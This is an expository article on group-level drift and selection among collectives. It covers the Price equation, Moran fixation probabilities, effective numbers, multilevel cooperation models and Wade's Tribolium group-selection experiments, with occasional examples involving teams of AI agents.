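# Group-level drift and the effective number of competing AI collectives

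## Selection, drift and the effective number of competing groups

Group-level drift is change in the make-up of a population of groups that occurs because some groups, by chance, leave more successors than others. It is the counterpart of genetic drift among organisms. The groups here are collectives, meaning that their members act together and the group itself can persist, end or give rise to successor groups. A village, a firm and a team of AI agents that works as a unit can all qualify. Collective-level selection is the change that occurs when a trait causes the collectives that have it to leave more successors, last longer or grow more. Selection is directional when it moves the average of a trait consistently one way over generations. Because chance also affects which collectives leave successors, the effect of directional selection is visible only with enough collectives and enough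 generations.

The idea of group-level drift is older than modern genetics. In *Drift*, the philosopher Anya Plutynski finds an early form of it in John Gulick's 1889 work on Hawaiian land snails. Gulick stressed natural catastrophes that destroy some members of a species regardless of their qualities, so he was considering the fate of whole subpopulations. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, who developed the mathematics of drift in the 1920s and 1930s, focused instead on chance in sexual reproduction, and later biologists applied their models to populations and species. Plutynski cautions that the sources of chance differ between levels, so the models need correcting. However, the formulas below depend on little that is specific to genes. They require a set of entities, successors to those entities, and some resemblance between the two.

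### Two ways to count success

Suppose two villages start with 50 people each. The first grows to 200 and founds no other village. The second stays at 50 and founds three new villages of 50. If success is the number of members a collective contributes to the next generation, the villages tie at 200. Biologists call selection on this count first-kind multilevel selection. If success is the number of collectives that descend from each village, counting a surviving village as its own successor, the second wins four to one. Selection on that count is second-kind multilevel selection.

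Whether we count members or successor collectives determines what we are explaining and how large the population is. If we count members, we are explaining why a type of member becomes common, and groups matter as the surroundings in which members thrive or fail (sometimes with selection inside each group opposing selection between groups). If we count successor collectives, we are explaining why a type of organisation becomes common, and the population consists only of the collectives, so a thousand agents in five teams are a population of five. When we count members, drift can be strong even if there are many of them, because group structure itself strengthens it. *Quantifying random drift in a multi-level selection model* (Geurts, 2024) starts from the established result that populations split into competing groups drift like much smaller populations.

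Counting successor collectives also requires knowing which collectives they descend from. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, points out that heritability and fitness presuppose knowing which organism is the parent of which. Parentage is usually clear among animals but often unclear among collectives. A firm may merge with a rival, or copy half its organisation from a competitor and half from a firm that closed years ago. A collective generation is one round in which successors that inherit the organisation of earlier collectives replace them. It exists only where someone can trace the lines of descent at least roughly.

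### The Price equation and covariance by chance

George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published in 1970 an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes an average. Let z be the value of a trait in each collective, w the number of successors each collective leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Let d be the difference between a collective's trait value and the average value among its successors. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is then

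Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·d)/w̄

The first term, selection, is positive when collectives with high trait values leave more successors, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when trait and success are uncorrelated. The second term covers imperfect inheritance. If successors copy their parents exactly and the number of collectives stays the same, so that w̄ is 1, the whole change equals the covariance.

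Suppose five collectives pool 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of what their members produce, an average of 30. The one that pools 50 per cent leaves three successors, those at 20 and 30 leave one each, and those at 10 and 40 leave none. The next generation has three collectives at 50, one at 30 and one at 20, so the average rises to 40. The covariance between pooling and number of successors is 10, which equals the rise in the average.

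This arithmetic does not depend on why the successful collective succeeded. The Price equation is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so the figures would be the same even if pooling were useless. The successor counts 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 can be assigned to five collectives in 30 ways. Five of these raise the average by 10 points or more, and another five lower it by at least as much. If the counts were assigned at random, the average of a trait with no effect would therefore shift by at least 10 points in one direction or the other a third of the time.

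More generally, when luck assigns the successors, the covariance averages out at zero over many repetitions, and its standard deviation is

σ·√(V/(N − 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait, N the number of collectives and V the variance of the successor counts (the population variance, which divides by N). In the example σ is 14.1 and V is 1.2, so the typical accidental shift is 7.7 points per generation. A hundred collectives with the same spread of traits and the same variance in success would typically shift by 1.6 points. A rise of 10 points would be hard to put down to luck there, while among five it is unremarkable.

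Geurts uses the Price equation to split change within groups and among groups into a part due to selection and a part due to drift. The method described the drift in a simulated population well, but Geurts found it difficult to explain from the drift terms how the long-run prospects of a new variant changed. A different calculation is more useful for that.

### The chance that a better variant takes over

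A new way of organising starts in one collective. Either it disappears or it spreads until every collective has it, and the probability of the second outcome is its fixation probability. The simplest model that yields an exact answer is the Moran process, in which the number of collectives stays at N. At each step one collective leaves a copy of itself, with odds in proportion to its fitness, and the copy displaces another collective at random. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, give the standard result for a variant whose fitness relative to the rest is r:

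fixation probability = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

The benchmark for other variants is the fixation probability of a neutral variant (r = 1), which is 1/N because each collective is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones.

| Relative fitness r | Fixation probability, N = 5 | Fixation probability, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.000003 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.091 |
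| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Selection is less effective among five collectives than among a hundred, even though a variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes over more often among five, with probability 0.24 against 0.091. A variant with no advantage would take over among five collectives with probability 0.20, so the advantage multiplies the probability by only 1.2, compared with nine among a hundred. The row for harmful variants shows the same effect. If variants 10 per cent better and 10 per cent worse than the norm arise equally often, one at a time, about 60 per cent of those that five collectives adopt are improvements, compared with almost all of those that a hundred adopt.

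Selection can still have a strong effect among few competitors when fitness differences are large. Among five collectives, a variant that doubles fitness has a slightly better than even chance of taking over, sixteen times the chance of one that halves fitness. But with so few competitors, selection cannot reliably favor modest advantages. As Pecho and colleagues note, fixation is never certain, because a beneficial variant can vanish by accident while it is still rare.

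The usual rule of thumb is that drift dominates when N_e·s is well below 1. Here N_e is the effective number of collectives, which the next part defines, and s is the selection coefficient, the proportional advantage in expected successors (so r = 1 + s). A formula in *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* (Müller, Kaj and Mugal, 2022) shows where the rule comes from. In a large idealised population, a variant with s above zero becomes fixed 2x/(1 − e^(−2x)) times as often as a neutral one, where x is the population size times s. When x is 0.1, the multiple is 1.1, hardly different from neutrality. It rises to 2.3 when x is 1 and to 20 when x is 10.

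The rule is accurate only to an order of magnitude. A hundred collectives with s = 0.1 have x = 10, yet the Moran process gives a multiple of 9 where Müller and colleagues' formula gives 20, because lifetimes as well as births are random in the Moran process, which makes drift about twice as strong. The way competitors displace one another also matters. Pecho and colleagues study "replacers", variants whose offspring always displace a rival of another type. In a population of 100, a replacer with no advantage in reproductive rate has a roughly 0.08 probability of taking over, eight times the ordinary neutral value. A firm that takes customers only from firms unlike itself would be a comparable case, and a calculation from growth rates alone would underestimate its chance of taking over.

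### Effective and census numbers

The census number of collectives is the count at a given time. The effective number, N_e, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, each successor draws its parent at random, independently of the others. Real collectives usually vary more in how many successors they leave, so N_e is usually smaller than the census number.

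Möhle (2023), in *On multi-type Cannings models and multi-type exchangeable coalescents*, sets out the definition for populations of constant size. Pick two members of one generation at random and find the probability that they have the same parent. N_e is one divided by that probability, which works out as

N_e = (N − 1)/V

with V again the variance in the number of successors. Five collectives with successor counts of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 make a convenient check. The five successors form ten pairs, and three of those pairs share a parent, so the probability is 0.3 and N_e is 3.3. The formula agrees, since V is 1.2 and 4/1.2 is also 3.3. It is no accident that V/(N − 1) stood under the square root in the expression for chance covariances: the typical accidental shift in a trait is σ/√N_e.

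| Successors left by each collective | V | N_e |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 collectives: one leaves 40, sixty leave 1, the rest none | 15.6 | 6.3 |

N_e can exceed the census number when success is more even than random drawing would make it, as in the top row. The bottom row matters more for collectives. If one of a hundred competitors supplies two fifths of the next generation, the hundred drift as much as six would under random drawing. Adding entrants that leave no successors would barely raise N_e. The formula uses the variance expected over many rounds, so a single round of five counts gives only a rough estimate. If some of the spread in success is due to the trait under study, that part is selection rather than drift.

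John Gillespie reached a similar result in the 1970s by letting the number of offspring vary at random with a finite variance. According to *Coalescent processes emerging from large deviations* (2023), N_e in his model is the true population size scaled by that variance. The assumption of finite variance fits some species poorly. In *Analysis of DNA sequence variation within marine species using Beta-coalescents*, Steinrücken, Birkner and Blath (2012) discuss animals such as oysters and cod, in which a single parent's offspring may replace a large fraction of the population in a lucky season. An earlier model they describe, fitted to DNA from Pacific oysters in British Columbia, put that fraction at 8 per cent. When one parent can contribute that much, drift no longer slows in proportion to the census number, and no single N_e fully describes the population. Steinrücken and colleagues caution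 that the oysters had only recently arrived from Japan, so their shallow family tree might reflect a small founding stock as much as uneven reproduction.

A small founding stock matters because N_e over several generations is the harmonic mean of the values in each:

N_e = t/(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_t)

Nine generations with an effective number of 100 and one with 5 give a long-term effective number of 34, although the ordinary average is 90.5. The one small generation has such a large effect because the variety lost in it stays lost unless someone reinvents it. Müller and colleagues find that genetic measures of selection settle quickly after a population shrinks and slowly after it grows. The present number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the drift that shaped them, especially in a field that has just expanded.

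### Why market shares answer a different question

Economists calculate their own effective number of competitors by dividing one by the sum of the squared market shares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal competitors. This number is easy to obtain for firms and products, but it is not the same quantity as N_e.

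The market-share number and N_e can differ widely. If the four firms keep their shares for a decade and each passes its organisation on to exactly one successor, the market-share number remains 3.3 but there is no drift among the organisations. If four firms of equal size all adopt the organisation of one of them, the market-share number is 4 and N_e is 1. The numbers differ because market share measures size at one moment, which is closer to a count of members than to a count of successor collectives, while N_e depends on how many successors each collective leaves in the next generation.

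The market-share number and N_e coincide in one situation, when every new collective picks a parent to copy with probability equal to that parent's market share. The chance that two newcomers pick the same parent is then the sum of the squared shares, so the two calculations are identical. A market-share number can therefore stand in for N_e only where there is evidence that newcomers copy in proportion to size.

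### How long selection needs to outrun drift

Fixation probability suits a single variant that either spreads or disappears. Many traits of collectives, such as the degree of specialisation or the amount of shared information, vary continuously. For these traits, the useful comparison is between how far selection moves the average and how far drift alone would move it.

Let i be the selection differential, the number of standard deviations by which the collectives' average, weighted by the number of successors each leaves, exceeds their unweighted average. Let h² be the collective-level heritability, the share of the variation among collectives that their successors inherit. If σ is the standard deviation among collectives, selection moves the average by i·h²·σ in one generation and by t·i·h²·σ in t generations.

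Drift has no preferred direction, so its steps partly cancel. The inherited part of the variation has variance h²·σ². Drawing N parents at random gives the average an accidental shift with variance h²·σ²/N in each generation. Variances of independent steps add up, and after t generations the typical displacement is h·σ·√(t/N). Dividing the response to selection by this displacement leaves

response/drift = i·h·√(N·t)

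The number of collectives and the number of generations enter only as a product. If success is more unequal than under random drawing, the effective number N_e replaces N.

Suppose that i is 0.2 and h² is 0.5. A differential of 0.2 is modest. Among five collectives whose success looks random, the trait would account for about a twentieth of the variance in successors. With five collectives and six generations, the ratio is 0.8. Drift alone would typically move the average further than selection would, and in roughly 22 of 100 histories the average would finish on the wrong side of its starting point. With 100 collectives and 50 generations, the ratio is 10, and the direction is practically certain. A statistician would begin to take the shift seriously at a ratio of about 2, which requires N·t to reach 200, either through two generations of 100 collectives or forty generations of five. Stronger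 selection requires fewer generations; if i were 1, five collectives would reach a ratio of 3.9 in six generations.

The derivation assumes that parents are a random sample apart from the effect of the trait, and that the variance stays constant. The second assumption soon fails in small populations. With N_e = 5, two collectives have a one-in-five chance of sharing a parent, so the chance that their lineages are still separate falls by a fifth with each generation back. If no new variants arise, expected variation shrinks at the same rate. About half is lost after three generations and 89 per cent after ten. With N_e = 100, only about 40 per cent is lost after fifty generations.

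This means that more generations no longer make up for fewer competitors. If the inherited variance falls by a fifth each generation and nothing else changes, the ratio for five collectives after six generations drops from 0.8 to about 0.7. However many generations pass, the ratio never rises much above 0.8, because selection runs out of differences to act on. Forty generations of five collectives can match two generations of a hundred only if new ways of organising keep appearing. The comparison matters for any field with only a few rivals, such as frontier AI products.

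### Drift and contingency

An outcome is contingent when it depends on earlier accidents, so that a rerun of the history could end differently. Drift is one source of contingency. If chance determines which of five collectives leaves descendants, a different one may well do so in a rerun.

Histories can diverge with almost no drift. Two identical populations of ten thousand collectives, under the same strong selection, could diverge because one happens to invent a workable form of central coordination first and the other a workable market among members. Each invention spreads because it works better than what came before, and it then makes the alternative unattractive to anyone who has built around it. Chance determined what arose and when, and selection spread it. Drift also doesn't always make the outcome contingent. A trait can drift for a while before strong selection drives it to the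 same value in every rerun.

Different endings in repeated histories are evidence of contingency, but they do not by themselves establish drift. Evidence of drift has to show that collectives with the trait left more successors than others for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### Process or outcome

Philosophers of biology have long disputed what "for reasons that had nothing to do with the trait" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry describes John Beatty's 1984 work, which treated both selection and drift as kinds of sampling. In selection, physical differences between organisms affect which of them become parents, whereas in drift those differences have no effect, just as colour has no effect on which balls a blindfolded person draws from an urn. Beatty saw a difficulty with this distinction, because fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring but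 may not. When less fit organisms leave more, the sampling was sensitive to physical differences and yet the result looks like an accident, so Beatty thought it hard to say whether the change should be called selection or drift.

Comparing populations of different sizes makes the problem clearer. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* uses the example of dark and light moths, where dark is the favoured colour. The light type is more likely to prevail in a small population than in a large one, even though the dark type has the same advantage in both. When the light type prevails in a small population, biologists say it won "because of drift".

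Roberta Millstein answered Beatty by defining selection and drift as processes, without reference to outcomes. The process is selection if heritable differences are causally relevant to success, even when the result is improbable, and drift if they are irrelevant. Millstein also shows that the two can produce the same pattern, since a frequency that rises and falls over the generations may come from drift or from selection in a changing environment. Brandon (2005), in *The difference between selection and drift*, agreed that Beatty's problem was serious but objected that distinguishing only between processes leaves the vast majority of real biological cases uncategorised. The objection has some force for collectives, because a firm's survival in a given year commonly depends on both its organisation and luck, and these do not act as two separate processes.

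The dispute matters less for calculation than its length suggests. The fixation formula and the response ratio treat the average effect of the trait as selection and the scatter around it as drift, and they give the same numbers whichever side is right. Millstein's point about identical traces matters more in practice, because it means that we can't tell which process was at work just from a record of a trait going up and down. We have to know why particular collectives succeeded.

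Godfrey-Smith treats that question as a matter of degree. One of his measures for describing populations, S, is the extent to which differences in reproductive success depend on parents' intrinsic features rather than external ones such as location. (This S is not the selection coefficient s.) If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family, intrinsic features explain none of the difference. A population where most differences in success arise this way has a low S and is subject mainly to drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives another example, in which plants of two genotypes, equally harmed by lead, scatter at random over clean and contaminated soil. By chance, one genotype lands mostly on contaminated soil, and the other produces more flowers and seeds. Genotype and success are now correlated, so the Price equation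 would give a positive selection term, but neither genotype is better than the other, and the entry classes the change as a type of drift.

Collectives are especially prone to this sort of luck because there are few of them, and they occupy a small number of very unequal places. A firm with an unusual structure may prosper because it opened in a growing city, and other firms will then copy its structure as its reputation spreads. To test whether the structure helped, we can have firms of the two types swap markets, as a botanist would swap the soils of two types of plant. If their fortunes also swap, the structure did not cause the difference.

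## How many groups the mathematical models require

A trait that helps collectives succeed can still fail to spread, either because there are so few collectives that drift among them outweighs its effect, or because it puts the members who carry it at a disadvantage to their groupmates. Drift among groups affects every trait, but this conflict between levels arises only if members compete within the group. Most mathematical models of group selection are about that conflict. They contrast cooperators, who give up some of their own fitness to benefit their group, with defectors, who give up none. There may be enough groups for cooperators to overcome defectors but still too few to overcome drift.

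### Leigh's three conditions

In 1983 the biologist Egbert Leigh concluded that selection between populations normally overrides selection within them only if three conditions hold: the populations exchange no migrants, each new population draws its founders from a single parent population, and the number of populations exceeds the effective number of individuals in each.

Let V be the heritable variance of a trait inside each population. Chance moves the average of a population of n individuals by an amount with variance V/n in each generation. Without migrants, any two populations drift apart independently from the time of their common ancestor. If populations replace one another at random, that ancestor lived on average N population lifetimes ago, which is N·L generations. The variance between populations is then about

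N·L·V/n

During one population lifetime, selection between populations acts once on this variance, while selection within populations acts L times on V. Write β_B for the strength of selection between populations, per population lifetime, and β_W for the strength of the opposing selection within them, per generation. Selection between populations wins when β_B·N·L·V/n is greater than β_W·L·V, or

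β_B/β_W > n/N

The lifetime L cancels because populations that last longer diverge further but also undergo more internal selection. If selection is equally strong at both levels, selection between populations prevails only if the number of populations, N, exceeds the number of individuals in each, n. With ten individuals per population and a hundred populations, selection between populations can prevail at a tenth of the strength of selection within them. With five populations, selection between them must be twice as strong as selection within them.

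One successful migrant into each population every L generations changes this result drastically. A migrant pulls its new population towards the average of the others, so differences no longer accumulate over many population lifetimes. The same calculation with this much migration gives

β_B/β_W > 2 + n/N

For a hundred populations of ten, the required ratio rises from 0.1 to 2.1, and for five populations it rises from 2 to 4. Adding populations cannot bring it below 2. The ratio rises even more if each new population draws its founders from all the others, because each then starts near the common average and has only its own lifetime in which to diverge. Selection between populations must then be roughly n times as strong as selection within them, however many populations there are.

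Biologists still cite similar conditions. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* lists rare migration between groups, small groups, close kinship within groups and the extinction of entire groups. According to its summary of the debate, most biologists think these conditions occur together so rarely that classical group selection is an unlikely source of cooperation.

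### Groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's 2006 model gives a threshold for cooperation that depends on the number of groups. The model has m groups, each with room for n individuals. Individuals reproduce one at a time, with odds that depend on their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the same group. Once a group is full, each birth usually displaces one of its members, but occasionally the group splits in two and another group disappears to make room. A cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to give a benefit b to the groupmates it interacts with. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators in the same group, but groups with many cooperators reproduce faster overall and therefore split more often.

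If splits are rare and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, a single cooperator is more likely than a neutral variant to take over a population of many groups when

b/c > 1 + n/m

For few groups, the condition is

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

The term m − 2 comes from combining two Moran processes, one inside the other. Because splits are rare, a new cooperator's descendants almost always either die out or take over their own group before it splits. Let w be the weight of payoffs in reproduction. When w is small, the probability that the cooperator's descendants take over their group is

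(1/n)·[1 − w(c(n − 1) + b)/2]

and the probability that this group's descendants then replace all the others is

(1/m)·[1 + w(m − 1)(b − c)/2]

A neutral variant takes over with probability 1/(nm). The product of the two probabilities exceeds 1/(nm) when (m − 1)(b − c) is greater than c(n − 1) + b, which rearranges to the condition with m − 2. The benefit b puts a cooperator at a disadvantage inside its group because the cooperator helps everyone there except itself.

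| Number of groups (n = 10) | Benefit per unit of cost must exceed | Approximation for many groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 2 | no benefit is enough | 6.0 |

With a hundred groups of ten, the benefit of cooperation, b, needs to be only slightly larger than its cost, c. With five groups of ten, b must be more than four times c, and the approximation understates this requirement by almost a third. With two groups, the left side of the inequality is b − c and the right side is c(n − 1) + b, so b cancels, because any benefit that helps the cooperator's group against its only rival sets the cooperator back equally relative to its groupmates. Only the cost terms remain, and the inequality can't hold however large the benefit is.

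Selection can have little effect even when the threshold is passed. Suppose that b is 5, c is 1 and w is 0.01. Five groups and a hundred groups both satisfy the condition, and in both cases a group of cooperators splits about 4 per cent more often than a group of defectors. A lone cooperator is 3.7 times as likely as a neutral variant to take over the population when there are a hundred groups, but only 1.01 times as likely when there are five. With five groups, selection between groups is just strong enough to offset selection within them, and drift almost entirely determines the outcome.

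### Thresholds when there are very many groups

Some models avoid drift among groups by assuming an enormous number of groups. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, start from a two-level Moran process, in which individuals replace others within their group and groups replace other groups with copies of themselves. They then let the number and size of groups grow without limit, which leaves only the competition between selection within groups and selection among groups.

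Cooperation survives if λ, the strength of selection among groups relative to selection within them, exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version of their game, where the benefits of cooperation just add up, the threshold is

λ* = θc/(b − c)

Here θ measures how scarce nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. It is 1 if every mixture of cooperators and defectors is equally common, and larger if highly cooperative groups are rarer. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Cooperation does not become universal even above the threshold. If λ is 1, the average payoff settles at 1, half the payoff of an all-cooperator group. As λ increases, the average approaches the all-cooperator payoff but never exceeds it.

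That ceiling matters when a group does best with only some of its members cooperating. Suppose that each pair of cooperators gets in each other's way, so that each loses 1.5. The best group is then two-thirds cooperators and earns an average of 0.67, while an all-cooperator group earns 0.5. No amount of competition among groups can raise the long-run average above 0.5. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection. Selection within the mixed group keeps changing the mixture that produced its higher payoff.

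The condition on θ is harder to satisfy when there are few groups. In an infinite population, selection can build on a tiny fraction of nearly all-cooperator groups, but a population of five groups may contain none. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (Velleret, 2020) studies where such groups might come from. Its model assumes that groups are large and that there are many more groups than members in each, which leaves random effects within groups but not among them. Chance can then make some groups fully cooperative even if cooperators began as a minority in every group, and those groups multiply and may eventually dominate.

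When chance within groups is weak, this route to cooperation depends on extremely rare events. To measure how rare they are, Velleret repeatedly set to zero any part of the simulated distribution of groups that fell below a small cutoff. This delayed or prevented the shift to cooperation, possibly even with a cutoff as small as 10⁻²⁰. In a real population of m groups, the smallest possible fraction is 1/m, so a path through a fraction of 10⁻²⁰ would require around 10²⁰ groups. Velleret calls the method questionable because the result depends partly on the grid used for the calculation. Even so, a prediction that assumes infinitely many groups can be wrong for any number of groups that could exist.

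The number of groups can also change during the contest. In simulations of competing social and asocial groups, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* finds that groups that are more social can take over only after the total number of groups reaches a threshold. Fast-reproducing asocial groups help the population reach that threshold during an early phase when many groups die. The asocial groups later go extinct, so a count taken at the end would miss them.

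### When success spreads through migrants

Leigh's ban on migrants makes sense if whole groups replace one another. It makes less sense if a successful group spreads by sending out members who join or found other groups, because selection then acts on the number of members a group contributes rather than the number of successor groups.

*Group selection by selective emigration* finds that mobility between groups weakly helps selection through emigrants, unlike selection through extinction. Only the size of the social group in which altruists interact has a large effect on the strength of selection through emigrants. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) also rejects a general rule against migration. It combines competition within and between groups with migration, and derives the conditions under which a rare social allele (a gene variant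 that affects how its carrier treats others) can invade. These results weaken Leigh's condition on migrants for altruism among members, but they don't help explain how a form of organisation spreads if migrants leave it behind.

Selection through emigrants may still have little effect relative to drift. Rouhani and Barton (1993), in *Group selection and the 'shifting balance'*, examine Sewall Wright's theory of how a species moves from one workable combination of traits to a better one when the combinations in between are worse. In Wright's theory, drift carries a small local population, or deme, through the worse combinations. The deme then grows and sends out more migrants, which help the better combination spread. Rouhani and Barton assume infinitely many demes, each with a size that rises with its average fitness to the power k. A large k means that crowding limits growth only weakly.

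When selection is weak, the extra migrants multiply the effect of selection relative to drift by about

1 + k/N

where N is now the number of individuals in a deme. Rouhani and Barton expect k to be around 1 in most populations, so for a deme of 100 the gain is about 1 per cent. Even with k = 10, when a 2 per cent difference in fitness changes the size of a deme by 22 per cent, the gain is only 10 per cent. Group selection raises selection appreciably relative to drift only if k is comparable with the deme size, and a population so weakly regulated would be on the verge of extinction.

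Better combinations could still spread widely in this model, because migration among many loosely connected demes favoured them even when all demes were the same size. But group selection contributed little to that advantage. Rouhani and Barton note that group selection could be much more effective if successful demes colonised empty sites, which is closer to how one firm or village founds another.

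### Neighbours that are also relatives

In the models so far, every group competes equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, arrange m groups of n individuals in a ring to study local competition. At each step an individual reproduces within its group, a whole group reproduces, or two individuals from neighbouring groups trade places. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to reproduce. A new group almost always displaces a neighbour of its parent when competition is local, whereas under global competition it is equally likely to displace any group.

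Cooperation is harder to sustain when groups compete locally. New groups settle beside their parents, and members move between neighbouring groups, so a cooperative group usually has cooperative neighbours. When it reproduces, it often displaces another cooperative group. Cooperative groups therefore lose part of their advantage because their rivals share it, which is known as the cancellation effect.

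The size of the effect depends on relatedness, which here measures how much more likely two individuals are to share ancestry than two drawn at random from the whole population. Let r₀ be the relatedness within a group and r₁ the relatedness between neighbouring groups. If individual and group replacement are equally likely to end a given member's life, and there are many groups, cooperation spreads under global competition when

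b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀

and under local competition when

b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁)

In this model, b is the increase in the group's reproduction. If r₀ were 0.5 and r₁ were 0.3, local competition would raise the threshold from 1 to 2.5. The actual comparison is less simple, because relatedness within groups tends to be higher under local competition, which helps cooperators. Even so, Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that, when selection is weak, the local threshold is always higher with more than three groups. With two or three groups, every group is a neighbour of every other, so the rules are equivalent.

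The gap also closes when migration becomes very rare, because nearly every group then consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Nothing changes when one cooperative group displaces another, so the contests that matter take place at borders between the two types. Cancellation is therefore strongest at intermediate migration rates, when neighbours resemble one another but groups remain mixed.

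Counting groups is difficult because distant groups may not compete with each other. Under global competition, the threshold for cooperation falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, but if competition is local, adding groups on the far side of the ring gives a group no new neighbours to displace. Akdeniz and van Veelen think local competition is more realistic for human groups. They cite the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile and who feud mostly with direct neighbours. They also warn that field studies commonly measure only how much groups differ genetically. If competition is local, this exaggerates how favourable conditions are for cooperation.

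### Why groups can strengthen drift among their members

Populations divided into competing groups can drift like much smaller ones, as Geurts noted, because members of a group succeed or fail together. When one group replaces another, all the members of the winning group gain successors and those of the losing group leave none. The number of successors per member therefore varies more than it would if members succeeded or failed independently, which lowers N_e.

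Suppose there are 100 groups of 100 members and no migration. Every ten member generations, new groups copy randomly chosen old ones. If we trace two members of different groups back, their lines of descent enter the same group after an average of 100 group generations, or 1,000 member generations. They take about another 100 member generations to reach a common ancestor inside that group. In an undivided population of 10,000, two members' lines would take an average of 10,000 generations to reach a common ancestor. The divided population therefore drifts like an undivided one of about 1,100 members.

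If m groups of n members each last L member generations, the effective number of members (N_e) is roughly m·L + n, compared with a census of m·n. Group structure lowers N_e if groups last for fewer generations than they have members. If groups last much longer, isolation preserves the differences between them, and N_e can exceed the census. In the example, groups that lasted 200 generations would raise N_e to about 20,000.

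The same reasoning applies when the collectives belong to larger units. A hundred workshops owned by five companies count as a hundred collectives. But if workshops close when their company fails, and a successful company opens new ones modeled on those it already has, the effective number of workshops may be much closer to five.

### When members do not compete to reproduce

The thresholds of Leigh and of Traulsen and Nowak depend on opposition from within the group, but some groups suppress this opposition without competition between groups. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, discusses alleles that spread by meiotic drive, meaning that they get into more than their fair share of an organism's eggs or sperm. Such an allele can spread even if it raises the death rate of the whole population. However, selection within the population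 can also favour an "honest" meiosis that resists the allele. Individual and group advantage then coincide, regardless of the number of rival populations.

In other groups, members do not reproduce in the relevant sense. An employee who follows a firm's procedure does not produce copies of it that compete with colleagues' copies. The same holds for a team of AI agents if a developer starts every member from a fixed set of instructions and changes the team only as a whole. The trait belongs to the collective, so selection within the collective has no cost c to act on. Collectives with a thousand members are then at no disadvantage compared with collectives of ten, and Leigh's requirement that the number of groups exceed the number of members in each group no longer applies.

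Competition among members can return if a collective copies its most successful members. A firm that promotes salespeople by individual revenue may spread the habit of hoarding customers, even if hoarding harms the firm. A developer who builds the next version of a team from the agents with the highest individual scores could do the same. Whether the thresholds for cooperation apply therefore depends on what the collective copies when it replaces or adds members.

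Drift among collectives remains even when the members of each collective have the same interests. Shared interests reduce the number of competing collectives needed for selection to be effective, but a handful is enough only when some collectives have a large advantage over others.

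## Laboratory selection on whole groups of beetles and microbes

An experimenter can give some groups a very large advantage by choosing which ones found the next generation. The experimenter then knows the number of groups and generations and the strength of selection. A parallel set of groups with randomly chosen parents shows how far chance alone would have moved the trait. Biologists have run such experiments on beetles, plants, fish and communities of microbes since the 1970s.

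### Flour beetles in 48 vials

The American biologist Michael Wade published the first such experiment in two papers, in 1976 and 1977. Wade (1976), *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected whole populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* by the number of adults in them. Each treatment had 48 populations, each started with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults and set up the next 48 populations. For the high treatment, he divided the largest population into as many groups of 16 as it would supply, then the second largest, and so on until he had 48 groups. For the low treatment, he did the same starting from the smallest. Every new population therefore had a single parent population.

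Wade also ran two control treatments. In one, every population founded exactly one successor, so there was no selection among populations. In the other, he picked the parent populations at random and let each found several successors, while the rest died out.

The selected populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. After nine rounds, the high populations averaged 178 adults and the low ones 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Over the same period, the average in the populations that each founded one successor fell from more than 200 to about 50. Selection for high numbers had therefore mostly prevented a decline, and it would have seemed to fail if the high populations had been compared only with their own starting point.

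Wade attributed the decline in the controls to selection among the beetles within each population. Larvae of this species eat eggs, and later work traced the changes in population size to heritable differences in this cannibalism, as Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000) note in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*. In the high treatment, selection among groups therefore opposed selection within them, as in the models of cooperation, and was the stronger of the two.

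### What random extinction measures

When every population founds one successor, the variance in the number of successors is zero, so populations cannot drift as units, although chance still affects which beetles breed inside each one. Random extinction adds drift among populations but not selection. The difference between the two controls is therefore the effect of group-level drift, and the difference between the random control and the high treatment is the effect of selection among populations.

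Drift in these treatments was stronger than one would expect from 48 vials. In the high treatment, a population of 178 adults supplies eleven groups of founders, so four such populations fill 44 vials and a fifth fills the rest. Two new populations then have a one-in-five chance of sharing a parent, which makes the effective number of populations 5. Traits unrelated to population size would therefore have drifted as fast as they would among five populations. In the low treatment, a population of 20 adults supplies only one group, so by the end nearly all the populations had to be used as parents and selection among them almost stopped.

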